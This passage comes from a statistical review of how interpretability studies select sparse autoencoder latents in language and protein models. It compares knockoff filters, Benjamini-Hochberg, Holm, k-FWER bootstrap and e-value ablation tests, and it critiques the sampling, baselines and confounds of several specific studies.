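| 8905 | 1.553 | 74.2% | 0.195 | 0.26 |
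| 1281 | 1.498 | 65.8% | 1.525 | 2.3 |
| 26371 | 1.289 | 5.2% | 0.161 | 3.1 |
| 2831 | 1.065 | 67.3% | 1.347 | 2.0 |
| 2368 | 1.005 | 66.4% | 1.412 | 2.1 |
| 6844 | 0.986 | 66.4% | 0.736 | 1.1 |
| 3637 | 0.972 | 56.1% | 1.683 | 3.0 |
| 18739 | 0.957 | 6.5% | 0.098 | 1.5 |
| 18741 | 0.846 | 27.9% | 0.116 | 0.42 |
| 13771 | 0.824 | 65.8% | 0.390 | 0.59 |

Latent 8905 ranks first, and Enkhbayar suggests that it encodes a broadly relevant sentiment pattern. The ranking only weakly supports this, because a regression coefficient depends on the units of its variable. The preprint describes centering the latents but not rescaling them to a common variance. If they kept their original scale, the coefficient of 1.553 on latent 8905 would change the log-odds of a positive label by about 0.4 when the latent fires at its average strength. Latent 3637 ranks seventh, but its coefficient of 0.972 would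 change the log-odds by about 2.9. A latent and its knockoff have the same scale, so the sign of W still compares them fairly, but the list does not rank latents by importance.

Five of the ten latents each fire on 65.8% to 67.3% of items. They may fire on largely the same items, perhaps in response to something as simple as length, or the similar rates may be a coincidence. Example texts would help settle this, but the preprint doesn't include any. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the method doesn't explain what the selected latents represent.

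The text gives the firing rates of these ten latents as 26% to 74%, but two of them fire on fewer than 7% of items. Elsewhere, Enkhbayar uses the wider range, 5% to 74%, to argue against filtering latents by activation, the method the study used to choose its 512 candidates.

### The 77.4% accuracy has three descriptions

Enkhbayar reports that a classifier reached 77.4% accuracy on its training data and takes this to confirm that the latents encode sentiment. But he describes the classifier's inputs inconsistently. In a figure caption, they are only the 129 selected latents. In the results section, they are first all 1,024 columns of originals and knockoffs, and then only 512 latents.

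The number of columns matters because a classifier can fit its training data partly by chance. If a coin flip decided the label of each of the 4,096 items, an unpenalized least-squares classifier would reach roughly the following accuracy on the items it was fitted to.

| Columns | Training accuracy with coin-flip labels |
|---|---|
| 129 | 57% |
| 512 | 65% |
| 1,024 | 72% |

With 1,024 columns, 77.4% is only about five points above this chance level. The gap would be much larger with 129 columns, although choosing those 129 for their large coefficients on the same items would also raise the chance level. Enkhbayar compares the result with 50%, which is too low a baseline for training accuracy in any of the three versions.

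An L1 penalty reduces this kind of overfitting, but the penalty in the study must have been much weaker than the printed formula implies. The formula adds the sum of the absolute coefficients to the average logistic loss. With every coefficient at zero and no intercept, the total is log 2, or about 0.69. The best fit can't have a higher total, so its absolute coefficients can't add up to more than 0.69. Yet latent 8905 alone has a W of 1.553, which requires a coefficient of at least that size. The software probably used a different convention. The widely used scikit-learn applies C to the summed loss instead of the average, which for 4,096 items makes the penalty 4,096 times weaker than the printed one. This wouldn't invalidate the selection, but anyone who implemented the formula as printed would get different results.

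### Whether the guarantee applies

As the abstract correctly states, the FDR guarantee depends on a Gaussian surrogate for the distribution of the latents, so the 10% limit is a target that the procedure may or may not have met. This contradicts the list of contributions, which claims control "regardless of the underlying distribution", with no assumption of normality, and the conclusion, which calls the limit provable.

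Enkhbayar links to public code but doesn't state in the preprint how the analysis reduced each latent's activations on many tokens to one number per item, or what value of s it used. Both details would help to judge the knockoffs. The formula for s implies that it was at least 0.004, because the ridge keeps the smallest eigenvalue at 0.002 or above. If the latents had unit variance, sampling error alone would reduce s to about 0.84 even for 512 uncorrelated normal variables, so the cap of 0.95 probably didn't apply. The correlation between each latent and its knockoff could then have been anywhere from 0.16 to 0.996. A long list of selections suggests that s wasn't at the very bottom of its range, but the preprint should have reported the value.

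If the latents didn't have unit variance, a single s would also affect them unequally. The correlation between a latent and its knockoff would be 1 − s/variance. With s = 0.1, it would be 0.5 for a latent with a variance of 0.2 and 0.975 for one with a variance of 4, so the second latent would be much harder to distinguish from its knockoff in the regression.

The guarantee also requires independent items, but SST-2's training items are not all independent, because they must consist largely of phrases cut from the same sentences. TensorFlow lists 67,349 training items in the version from GLUE, the benchmark collection Enkhbayar used, but the whole treebank behind SST-2 has only 11,855 sentences, according to a copy of its description on AlphaNeural. The treebank also has labels for the phrases inside each sentence. A page on Hugging Face gives 76,961 labels for the two-way task when phrases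 are included and 6,920 for training sentences alone. TIB's *SST2, IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes* lists a sentence-level version with 6,920 training, 872 validation and 1,821 test sentences. GLUE's validation and test splits are the same sizes as that version's, so the extra items are in the training split. TensorFlow's description of the labels as sentence-level only therefore can't be right for that split.

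GLUE's training set has nearly ten items per sentence. If Enkhbayar drew the 4,096 items at random, roughly four in ten would share a sentence with another item in the sample. Phrases from the same sentence often have similar activations and the same label. A null latent is therefore more likely to be associated with the label by chance than its knockoff, which has fresh random noise for every item.

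The effect on the FDR is probably small. On average, an item would share its sentence with only about 0.5 other sampled items. If activations and labels both have a correlation of 0.5 within sentences, the variance of a null latent's chance association with the label rises by about 13%. If its knockoff had no such increase, the latent would have a positive W about 52% of the time instead of 50%, and the FDR might rise from 10% to about 11%. The problem would be worse in a larger sample: with all 67,349 items, each would share a sentence with nearly nine others. Keeping one item per sentence would avoid the problem.

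### Association with a label that people supplied

Enkhbayar states that the selected latents are statistically associated with the task but not necessarily causally important, yet elsewhere calls them "genuine computational patterns", a stronger claim than the experiment can support. The labels are people's judgments of the texts, and the experiment never had Pythia-70M classify sentiment. Enkhbayar used the knockoffs in a separate regression and never put them into the language model. Guo and colleagues cite the study as work that controls selection errors but doesn't test the effect of an intervention.

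According to the preprint, intervention studies fail to correct for testing hundreds of latents. Analysts can correct those tests too. For example, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera computes e-values from paired ablations and applies e-BH to them.

### The checks that matter most

A test with planted signals would be the most valuable addition, because the 10% target depends on the surrogate. Enkhbayar could keep the 512 latents and 4,096 items, generate labels from a known subset of the latents, and count how often knockoff+ selects the others. Each repetition requires only one more regression like the one already run. If the average share of false selections stayed near 10% for several plausible kinds of label, the list of 129 latents would be much more convincing.

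The next step is to draw the knockoffs repeatedly. Enkhbayar writes that features passing the filter should replicate on new data, but the study used only one seed, so it isn't known whether they would pass again on the same data. Averaging e-values over many draws would give a more stable list. A latent selected in a run like this one gets an e-value of 512/12, or about 42.7. To select 129 latents at the 10% false discovery rate level, each must have an average e-value of at least 39.7. If every run resembled the first, a latent would have to pass in about 93% of them to stay on the list.

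*Data-driven sparse identification of governing PDEs via knockoff filters and multi-criteria trade-offs* (2026) uses knockoffs to find the equations that describe physical systems, and it combines runs in this way. It notes that if each run uses the same target false discovery rate as the final list, the list can include candidates at a stricter target that it leaves out at a looser one. The stricter target raises the threshold in each run, which leaves fewer strongly negative values and so increases the e-values of the surviving candidates. Fixing the target for the individual runs in advance prevents this.

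Accuracy on held-out data would be less ambiguous than the 77.4%. GLUE's 872 validation sentences would be enough, with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points at that accuracy. A random split of the training items would be less suitable because phrases from the same sentence could end up in both parts. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses a stricter design on SAEs for two larger Pythia models. It divides 1,200 sequences into separate parts for training the SAE, scoring the latents and testing them, and compares each latent with controls that have a similar firing rate and mean activation.

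The most informative test would compare classifiers built on the 129 selected latents, the 383 rejected ones and random sets of 129. If the rejected latents predicted sentiment well on new sentences, they couldn't be mostly noise, although knockoff+ might still have correctly excluded many of them as redundant.

A BH baseline with marginal p-values would show how many of the 512 latents are associated with sentiment. Latents that BH selects but the knockoff method doesn't might be redundant, and comparing the two lists would provide some data on the claim about naive methods. This analysis would also need to account for the phrases, for example by keeping one item per sentence.

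Permuting the labels is the least demanding check. Every selection after a shuffle is false, so knockoff+ should select one or more features in at most 10% of shuffles. A higher rate would suggest a programming error or badly unbalanced knockoffs, but passing the check would be little evidence that the surrogate is adequate.

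## Association studies that correct p-values across latents

Other researchers have computed a p-value for every latent and then corrected for the number of tests. Setlur and colleagues applied BH to latents of a protein model. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, used Holm's method to look for latents associated with a language model's mistakes. Carlson used a bootstrap to find out how people's survey answers change after they read something. All three studies test versions of the marginal null, but they differ in what they treat as an independent sample, which affects how far their lists can be trusted more than the choice of correction does.

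| | Protein model, layer 4 | GPT-2's mistakes | Survey answers on inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit treated as independent | one position in a protein | one prompt | one person's answer |
| Latents tested | 10,240 | 24,576 | 5,420 |
| Error rate controlled | FDR at 5% | FWER at 5% | 5% chance of five or more false selections |
| Latents selected | about 9,500 | 146 | 162 |

### Protein latents and the shape of the chain

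A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues. The protein language model ESM-2 treats each residue as a token. Setlur and colleagues trained SAEs on three layers of its 8-million-parameter version and asked whether the shape of the chain around a residue predicts where a latent fires.

For each latent, they took up to 500 of the proteins that activate it most and marked a residue as active if its activation was in the top fifth of the nonzero values. They trained a classifier to predict the active residues from 44 measurements of the surrounding chain, such as how sharply it bends and how many residues from distant parts of the chain lie close by. They scored the classifier by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.01 because latents fire on about 1% of residues.

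To get a p-value, they shuffled the active marks within each protein 100 times and compared the real score with the shuffled ones. They did the same for four other kinds of annotation, including database labels and position in the chain, and ran BH at 5% separately for each kind and layer.

They don't state how they turned the shuffles into p-values, but they cite Phipson and Smyth, who recommend the add-one rule. That rule implies a minimum list of 2,028 latents, but the minimum made no difference in practice because the shortest list they report has about 4,300, or 42% of the latents.

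| Layer | Latents selected for geometry | Of these, PR-AUC above 0.3 | Of these, PR-AUC above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.38% | 4.85% | 1.58% |
| 4 | 92.79% | 18.29% | 6.05% |
| 6 | 94.49% | 8.14% | 1.63% |

When nearly every latent passes, BH hardly corrects anything. At layer 4, its threshold for the last selected latent is 0.05 × 0.9279, or about 0.046. With the add-one rule, a latent passes if at most three of the 100 shuffles match its real score, compared with at most four for an uncorrected test at 0.05.

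If the p-values are valid, very few of these selections are due to chance. Only about 740 latents failed, and about 96% of true nulls should fail, so there can't be many more than 770 true nulls in all, of which about 30 would have passed.

The p-values are probably too small, though, because the shuffle assumes that the residues of a protein are exchangeable. Neighboring residues have nearly the same measurements, since their 21-residue windows share 20 residues, and latents often fire on runs of neighbors. Suppose a latent fires on ten consecutive residues for reasons unrelated to shape. The classifier will give all ten similar scores, so a chance match at one will usually be repeated at the others. Shuffling scatters the ten activations along the protein, where chance matches and mismatches tend to cancel out. Real scores therefore vary more by chance than shuffled ones, and too many null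 latents pass. Shifting the whole activation pattern along the chain by a random distance would keep the runs together and make a fairer control.

Setlur and colleagues did check for overfitting. They had trained the classifier on the real marks, which gives those marks an advantage over shuffled ones. A stricter test retrains the classifier after every shuffle, but it takes so much computation that they ran it only for layer 4. There it removed about 0.3% of the significant latents, or roughly 30, so overfitting explains very little of the result. However, retraining doesn't help with runs of neighbors if the shuffles still scatter them.

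The PR-AUC values are more informative than the share of latents selected because they come from 10,000 held-out proteins. More than four in five of the latents selected at layer 4 score below 0.3. A score of 0.1 is ten times better than guessing and easily significant with thousands of residues, but the chain's shape would still be a poor description of where such a latent fires. The researchers make the same distinction and focus on latents above 0.3, of which there are about 1,740 at layer 4.

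The selected shares also don't show which kind of annotation describes latents best. On the measure used for database labels that apply to whole proteins, even shuffled data gave a typical score of about 0.5, so the real labels had much less room to score higher. This partly explains why these labels cover 57% of latents at layer 4 while geometry covers 93%.

The study also counts a latent as annotated if any of the five kinds of annotation passes. The false discovery rate has a target of 5% within each of the five lists, but it can exceed 5% in the combined list, because false selections from different lists add up while true ones tend to overlap. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that their correction doesn't validate these combined totals. The effect is small at layer 4, where the other four kinds add only about 70 latents to the geometry list.

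### Latents that go with GPT-2's mistakes

The indirect object identification task tests whether a model can identify who receives something. A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". The task is popular in interpretability research because the answer is a single name and researchers have traced much of how GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) computes it.

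Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated 300 such prompts from four sentence templates, 29 names, eight places and eight objects. GPT-2 small got 239 right and 61 wrong. They ran each prompt through an SAE with 24,576 latents at layer 8 and averaged each latent's activation over the last three tokens. For each latent, they used a t-test to compare these averages between failed and successful prompts, then applied Holm's correction at the 5% level.

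They chose Holm over BH because they planned to compare every significant latent with its description. The stricter method makes sense here because someone interpreting each latent by hand could waste time on a false positive or invent an explanation for it. However, Holm only guards against errors due to chance.

The correction left 146 latents. Latent 17,491, which had the largest difference between failed and successful prompts, was about 56 times as active on average when the model failed. Its automatically generated label on Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of latents, refers to cryptographic keys.

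The latent detected "the keys", one of the eight objects in the prompts. It fired on 45 prompts, the same number that mentioned the keys, and 42 prompts in each group were failures. GPT-2 small failed on 93.3% of the prompts with keys and on 7.5% of the others.

### Why a stricter correction would have kept it

Holm's correction worked correctly here. Latent 17,491 is associated with failure on prompts generated in this way, so its marginal null is false and selecting it is a true discovery. Its t-statistic of 11.4 corresponds to a p-value of around 10⁻¹⁶, which would survive Holm's correction even if the SAE had a hundred trillion latents. More prompts would make the p-value smaller. Like the link between punctuation and ChatGPT's writing, this confound isn't due to chance, so a correction for multiple testing can't be expected to remove it.

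The p-value also depends on treating the 300 prompts as independent, although they use only eight objects. A latent that responds to one object has a one-in-eight chance of responding to the one the model handles worst. For a claim about objects in general, the evidence is therefore closer to p = 0.125 than to 10⁻¹⁶.

An analyst who suspects such a confound can compare failed and successful prompts that have the same object. Moghadasi and Ghaderi did something similar when they repeated the analysis without the 45 keys prompts, and only five latents passed. Part of that drop comes from lower power, because with 19 failures instead of 61, their cautious version of the t-test requires a statistic of about 6.9 instead of 5.3. But the largest standardized difference between the groups also fell by about half, from 2.93 to 1.40, which suggests that most of the original signal came from the keys.

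They also tested the interventional null by removing latent 17,491's contribution. If the latent caused the failures, accuracy on the keys prompts should have risen toward the 92.5% seen with other objects. It fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two on the 45 prompts. The ablation rules out the simplest causal account, but it doesn't show that the model ignores what the latent represents, because other latents that respond to "keys" could have the same effect, or the damage could happen before layer 8.

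There is some evidence of such near-copies. The top ten latents have standardized differences between 2.66 and 2.93, all far larger than any in the analysis without keys. When the researchers generated new prompts with other random seeds, the top latent often changed. Latent 17,491 came first in only one of the five runs, including the original, and three other latents came first in the other four. The failure rate on keys prompts stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%. The replications therefore support a finding about the word "keys" much better than one about any particular latent.

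A further check used AUC to compare how well different inputs predict failure. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed prompt gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Input to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Latent 17,491 alone | 0.839 |
| The 100 latents with the largest differences | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 latents | 0.933 |
| The 768 raw activations, without the SAE | 0.929 |

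A classifier based only on whether the prompt mentioned keys would have an AUC of (42/61 + 236/239)/2, or 0.838, so latent 17,491 predicts failure about as well as the word does. The top 100 latents did no better than the raw activations, even though the researchers apparently gave them an unfair advantage by ranking them on all 300 prompts, including the ones that the cross-validation later used for testing.

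### Allowing a few false selections

Carlson's framework is for economists who collect free-text answers. One of its examples is an experiment by Andre and colleagues on how Americans explained the inflation of 2021 and 2022. A third of the participants read an expert's explanation that pent-up demand after the pandemic caused the inflation, and a control group didn't. The next day, participants described the causes of inflation in their own words. Andre and colleagues coded the answers by hand for 16 factors. Carlson instead tested whether reading the explanation changed how often each of 5,420 latents fired.

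The label here is whether a person was randomly assigned to read the account, which removes the problem with the keys. Any difference between the groups beyond chance must come from reading the account or from who returned for the follow-up. A significant latent is therefore evidence that the account changed people's answers. It doesn't show how the language model works, because the model is used only to measure the texts.

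Carlson controls the k-FWER, the probability of k or more false selections. With k = 1, this is the ordinary FWER. With k = 5 and a level of 5%, the analysis may often include up to four false selections but should include five or more at most 5% of the time.

For an experiment that assigns half the participants to each group, the basic procedure works as follows.

1. For each text and latent, set X to 2 if the latent fires and the writer was treated, to −2 if it fires and the writer was a control, and to 0 if it doesn't fire. A latent's average X estimates the difference in firing rates between the groups. Dividing it by its standard error gives a t-statistic.
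2. Subtract each latent's average from its X values. Draw one random number per text from a standard normal distribution, multiply all of that text's values by it, and recompute every latent's statistic.
3. Record the kth largest absolute statistic. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and find the value c that only 5% of the recorded numbers exceed.
4. Select every latent whose real t-statistic is above c in absolute value.

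The second step simulates data in which the treatment has no effect. All the latents on a text share the same random number, so latents that tend to fire together still have correlated statistics. If an SAE has many nearly identical latents, one unlucky sample can push five of them to extreme values at once, and c rises to allow for this. The analyst doesn't have to assume how the latents depend on each other.

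Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf published a fuller version in 2007, which continues if at least k latents pass. It recomputes c for the remaining latents together with the k − 1 selected latents that give the highest c, because that many of the selected latents might be false discoveries. It stops when no more latents pass.

Carlson objects to BH because the dependence between latents is complicated, the correction for arbitrary dependence reduces power too much, and the FDP in a single analysis can be far above the FDR. Knockoffs require assumptions about the distribution of the variables and test the conditional null that a latent doesn't help predict who read the account once the other latents are known. That null would suit this experiment poorly, because economists want to know whether reading the account changed a theme, which it can do even if a similar latent makes this one redundant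 for prediction.

The k-FWER guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, and only if k stays small. It also requires the fifth power of log(pn) to be small compared with n, where n is the number of texts and p the number of latents. For 758 texts and 5,420 latents, that fifth power is about 819,000, more than a thousand times n. Such conditions ignore constants, so this doesn't show that the method fails, but the theorem alone is weak support for it at this sample size.

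A placebo test is better evidence. The analyst randomly assigns the texts to fake treatment groups, so every selection is false, and raises k until the method selects too many latents. In one of Carlson's examples, k could exceed 1,700 before this happened.

### What a larger k buys

In the inflation experiment, Carlson selected 97 latents with a Bonferroni correction, 106 with the bootstrap at k = 1, and 162 at k = 5. Accounting for the correlations between latents added nine latents, and tolerating up to four false selections added another 56.

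The table compares this experiment with three others that Carlson reanalyzed. The last column shows four divided by the length of the k = 5 list. If the guarantee holds, the FDP stays at or below this value in at least 95% of repetitions.

| What the treated group received | Texts | Latents tested | Selected, k = 1 | Selected, k = 5 | Limit on the FDP, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert account of inflation | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 | 2.5% |
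| A news article on inflation that they chose | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 | 24% |
| A tweet whose author had read an article before taking a stand | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 | 27% |
| Access to ChatGPT for writing an email | 138 | 5,435 | 46 | 128 | 3.1% |

Allowing four false selections matters little when the list is long, but in the second and third experiments up to a quarter of the list could be false. Researchers should therefore choose k in advance, based on roughly how many latents they expect to find. Carlson suggests choosing a few values of k beforehand, such as 1, 5 and 10, and reporting the smallest one at which each latent enters the list.

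A related method sets a limit on the FDP. It adds the next strongest latents to the k-FWER list and assumes that all the additions are false. For a limit of 10%, the list of 162 latents can grow to 175, because at most 17 of those would be false. The list of 17 latents can't meet the limit, so the method returns nothing. Unlike FDR control, this method gives a limit that applies to most individual lists.

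Controlling the number of false selections also helps with duplicates. In the email experiment, three selected latents responded to the phrase "I hope this email finds you well". Merging near-copies into one finding can raise the FDP of a BH list far above its target. With the k-FWER, merging can't increase the number of false findings, because each finding made up entirely of false selections accounts for at least one of the four allowed. The share of false findings can still rise as the list gets shorter.

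### A selected latent can have the wrong description

These tests select latents by index, and the researcher still has to work out what each one responds to. In the inflation experiment, latent 1174 became more common after people read the account, and the increase was nearly as large as the one in hand-coded mentions of pent-up demand. The claim that this latent responds to words like "consumer", "demand" and "spending" requires separate evidence.

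Carlson gets that evidence from texts held out of the analysis, which were 15% of the total in this experiment. A language model writes a short description of the latent based on the ten texts in the main sample on which the latent is most active. A second model uses only this description and the text itself to predict whether the latent fires on each held-out text. Carlson calls a latent well interpreted if these predictions are right more than 75% of the time.

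Accuracy is a lenient standard for rare latents. If a latent fires on 5% of the held-out texts, a description that matches none of them is still 95% accurate. Carlson also defines versions based on precision, the share of matching texts on which the latent fires, and recall, the share of texts activating the latent that match the description. Either would reveal this failure, but the published results use accuracy.

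Some latents pass the first test but fail the second. In the experiment with self-chosen news articles, all three latents selected at k = 1 had significant effects, but none had a description that reached 75%. A label that scored well elsewhere may also not fit the study's texts. The label for latent 17,491 in GPT-2 small was about cryptographic keys and had an automatic score of 96 out of 100, but in the 300 prompts the latent fired on keys that one person hands to another. Carlson therefore writes and checks new descriptions on the study's own texts.

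*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) covers latents of a model that predicts protein structures. Jedryszek and Crook first tested whether each latent responds to anything consistent. They showed a language model four pieces of protein on which the latent fires and one on which it doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Of 141 latents, 17 passed.

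They then split each description into a claim about the type of amino acid and a claim about its context, such as binding zinc. All 17 claims about amino acids held up against a database, but only 11 of the 16 testable claims about context did. To test a zinc claim, for example, they looked only at the two amino acids named in the description and checked whether the latent favored occurrences at zinc sites. This avoids crediting a latent with detecting context when it only detects the amino acid, just as comparing prompts with the same object avoids crediting a latent with detecting failure when it only detects the object.

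The odd-one-out test had a similar weakness. A simple rule based only on which amino acids the latent fired on was right 36.3% of the time, compared with 34.3% for the language model. Passing the test therefore shows little more than that a latent tends to fire on certain amino acids. Jedryszek and Crook also note that some context claims may have failed for lack of data, and that confirming a description doesn't establish that the model uses the latent.

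### Choosing latents on some texts and testing on others

Another approach, HypotheSAEs (Movva et al., 2025), trains an SAE on text embeddings, selects latents that predict a labeled outcome, and has a language model turn them into plain-language hypotheses. A researcher can then test this short list instead of thousands of latents.

A follow-up test of selected latents needs texts that were not used to select them. Suppose that 5,000 latents are all unrelated to the label and an analyst picks the 20 with the smallest p-values. If the analyst tests these 20 on the same texts with a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, the threshold is 0.05/20 = 0.0025. About 12 of the 5,000 latents should have p-values below that by chance, and they will all be among the 20. On fresh texts, the chance that any of the 20 passes is at most 5%.

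Splitting the texts reduces the number of tests but also the amount of data for each, so it doesn't necessarily find more latents. For example, a latent with an expected z-score of 5 on all the texts has about a 72% chance of reaching the z-score of about 4.4 that Bonferroni requires for 5,000 tests. On half the texts, its expected z-score is 3.5. It then has about a 75% chance of ranking in the top 20 on the first half and a 70% chance of passing the lower threshold of 3.0 for 20 tests on the second, so its chance of doing both is about 52%.

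Carlson doesn't use the labels to filter latents. An outcome-based filter would narrow the range of possible discoveries and give the researcher another choice to adjust. It could also remove latents that the treatment strongly affects but that explain little of the difference between the groups. Carlson needs no separate selection sample because the SAE was fixed before the study's data arrived.

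The main reason to hold out texts is to test the descriptions. A language model or a person can mark whether each held-out text fits a statement such as "mentions keys", without seeing the latent's activations. The analyst can then test whether those marks are associated with the label. The resulting p-value applies to the statement rather than to the latent. A poor description of a predictive latent may fail this test, and a description that misrepresents its latent may pass because what it describes also happens to predict the label.

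## Studies that test latents by intervening on the model

Testing the interventional null requires experiments on the model. If the model's computation involves no randomness, running a prompt once with the ablation and once without it shows exactly what the ablation does on that prompt. The researcher still doesn't know what it does on untried prompts, so they use a statistical test to judge whether the effect holds on average over a population of prompts. When they test many latents, some will again pass by chance.

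If each latent has a p-value for its ablation effect, the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure can correct for testing many latents. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) does this for latents that respond to a single vocabulary item, in six models and three families of SAEs. Khera uses e-values instead, which allow any dependence between latents and let the researcher stop the experiment at any time.

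### How repeated ablations become an e-value

A researcher can build an e-value by betting against the null. Suppose that under the null, ablating a latent is no more likely to lower the probability of the right answer than to raise it. The researcher starts with a capital of 1 and, before each new prompt, stakes a fraction λ of the current capital on a drop in that probability. The model then runs twice, with and without the ablation. A drop multiplies the capital by 1 + λ and a rise multiplies it by 1 − λ. If nothing changes, for instance because the latent doesn't fire, the capital stays the same.

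When drops and rises are equally likely, the average factor is

½(1 + λ) + ½(1 − λ) = 1

so the expected capital stays at 1. It falls if drops are the less likely outcome. The final capital is therefore an e-value. If the ablation does tend to hurt, the capital grows exponentially: fifteen drops in a row at λ = 0.5 give 1.5¹⁵ ≈ 438. The table shows roughly how many prompts it takes to reach 297, the value that mattered in Khera's study, with the best choice of λ. It counts only prompts on which the ablation changes the probability.

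| Share of prompts on which the probability drops | Best λ | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | about 280 |
| 75% | 0.5 | about 44 |
| 90% | 0.8 | about 15 |

The researcher doesn't know the best λ in advance but can adjust it after each prompt, because a bet is fair as long as it depends only on earlier prompts.

This simple version ignores the size of each change. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes a more general version that works with any score B between 0 and 1. To bet against the claim that the average score is μ, the researcher multiplies the capital by 1 + λ(B − μ) after each prompt. Setting μ above the level of no effect tests whether the effect exceeds a minimum size. A minimum is useful because ablating almost any latent that fires changes the output slightly, and with enough prompts even a trivial effect can produce a huge e-value.

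Repeating an ablation on the same prompt adds no evidence, since it gives the same result. Each prompt has to be a new draw from the population, so templated prompts are a problem here too.

### How e-BH selects from the e-values

As in derandomized knockoffs, e-BH can select k of m latents at a target of q only if each has an e-value of at least m/(q·k). With 89 latents and q = 0.05, the requirement for selecting six is

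89 / (0.05 × 6) ≈ 297

A latent selected on its own would need 1,780.

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, introduced e-BH and proved that it controls the FDR under any dependence between the e-values. The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose e-BH selects K latents. Each has an e-value e of at least m/(q·K), which means that

1/K ≤ q·e/m

A selected null latent adds 1/K to the FDP, so it adds at most q·e/m. An unselected null latent adds 0, which is also at most q·e/m because e-values can't be negative. The FDP is therefore at most q/m times the sum of the null latents' e-values. Each null latent's e-value has an expected value of at most 1, and the expected value of the sum is the sum of the expected values, even if the e-values are dependent. So with m₀ true nulls, the FDR is at most q·m₀/m.

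Dependence between test results is hard to avoid in ablation experiments because researchers usually test every latent on the same prompts. If the model only just gets a prompt right, many ablations may change its answer. To guarantee control of the false discovery rate, researchers would need to use BH with its correction for arbitrary dependence, which divides q by about 5.1 for 89 latents.

The proof requires only that each selected e-value be large enough for the length of the list. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) points out that a researcher may therefore select any K latents whose e-values all exceed m/(q·K), and that no similar result holds for p-values. After seeing the results, the researcher could drop latents that have no readable description, provided the remaining ones meet the higher threshold for a shorter list. Cutting six latents to three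 raises the threshold from 297 to 593.

This flexibility reduces statistical power. A drop on all fifteen prompts has an exact one-sided p-value of 1/2¹⁵, or about 0.00003. Betting with λ = 0.5 gives an e-value of 438 for the same data, which e-BH treats as BH treats a p-value of 1/438, or about 0.002. Wang and Ramdas note that p-values will often give more powerful tests when their assumptions are true.

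### Why the experiment can stop at any time

Researchers often check their results as the data come in and stop once the evidence looks convincing, which raises the false positive rate of an ordinary test. If a researcher tests for significance at 0.05 after each tenth of the data and stops at the first significant result, the chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis is about 19%.

Bets avoid this problem because no stopping rule gives a player an advantage in a fair game. Suppose λ = 0.5 and the researcher stops after a win on the first prompt but otherwise tries one more. The capital ends at 1.5 with probability 1/2, at 0.75 with probability 1/4 and at 0.25 with probability 1/4. The average is still

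0.75 + 0.1875 + 0.0625 = 1

This capital is an example of an e-process, a running total whose expected value under the null is at most 1 whenever the researcher stops. A researcher with 89 latents can apply e-BH after every batch of prompts and stop when the list of selected latents is long enough, and the FDR guarantee still holds. The researcher can also resume the experiment later. A latent with an e-value of 30 when the experiment stopped needs only a tenfold gain on new prompts to reach 300.

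Asiaee uses the same bets to estimate effect size, betting against every possible average μ at once and ruling out any μ against which the capital reaches 20. The remaining values form a confidence sequence, a range that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true average throughout the experiment. Asiaee applied this method to groups of GPT-2 small's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, on the indirect object task. Copying the activations of 13 heads from an intact prompt into a corrupted one restored about 97% of the original behavior. Showing that the average was at least 90% took 102 prompts with the betting method and 1,875 with a simpler bound that doesn't account for the scores' low variance.

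A confidence sequence covers one component chosen in advance. For scans of many components, Asiaee suggests a Bonferroni correction or FDR control with e-values, and calls the e-value approach the immediate next step.

### Six latents from ablations and none from knockoffs

Khera presented the e-value method for latents as a poster at a 2026 workshop, and only an abstract appears to be public. In a synthetic task with known causal effects, the method made no false discoveries in ten runs with different random seeds, at a target FDR of 5%. It found latents with larger effects more often. The lack of false discoveries agrees with the theory but hardly tests it, because a method that made a false discovery in a quarter of all runs would still have about a 6% chance of making none in ten runs.

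Khera then tested 89 latents of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, again at 5%, and e-BH selected six. The sixth-largest e-value must therefore have been at least 297 and the seventh-largest below about 254. Gaussian knockoffs selected none on the same data.

This contrast is weak evidence about which method is better, because the methods test different nulls. The ablations test the interventional null, while knockoffs test the conditional null for some label that the abstract doesn't specify. If two similar latents both affect the output, ablating each one may reveal an effect, but the conditional null may be true for both or hard to reject for either. The ablations also use the edited model's outputs, which knockoffs don't use.

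The minimum list length could explain the empty list by itself. The abstract doesn't give the knockoff settings, but if Khera used knockoff+ at 0.05, it could only have returned an empty list or at least 20 latents. If only about six latents added information, an empty list was almost certain, however good the knockoffs were. The knockoff rule without the added 1 has no such minimum, so an empty list would be more informative there.

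A better comparison would apply BH to p-values from the same paired ablations. Both methods would then test the same effect, so any difference in their results would come from using p-values rather than e-values. It would also help to run knockoff+ at 0.2, where the minimum number of latents it can select, if it selects any, is five.

According to Khera, five of the six latents have published interpretations that match the structure of the task. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of the other 83 candidates also have matching interpretations. If half of all the candidates did, six chosen at random would include at least five of them about one time in ten. Published interpretations can also be wrong for a particular set of prompts, as the "cryptographic keys" label was on this task.

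### Why association scores don't determine the effect of an edit

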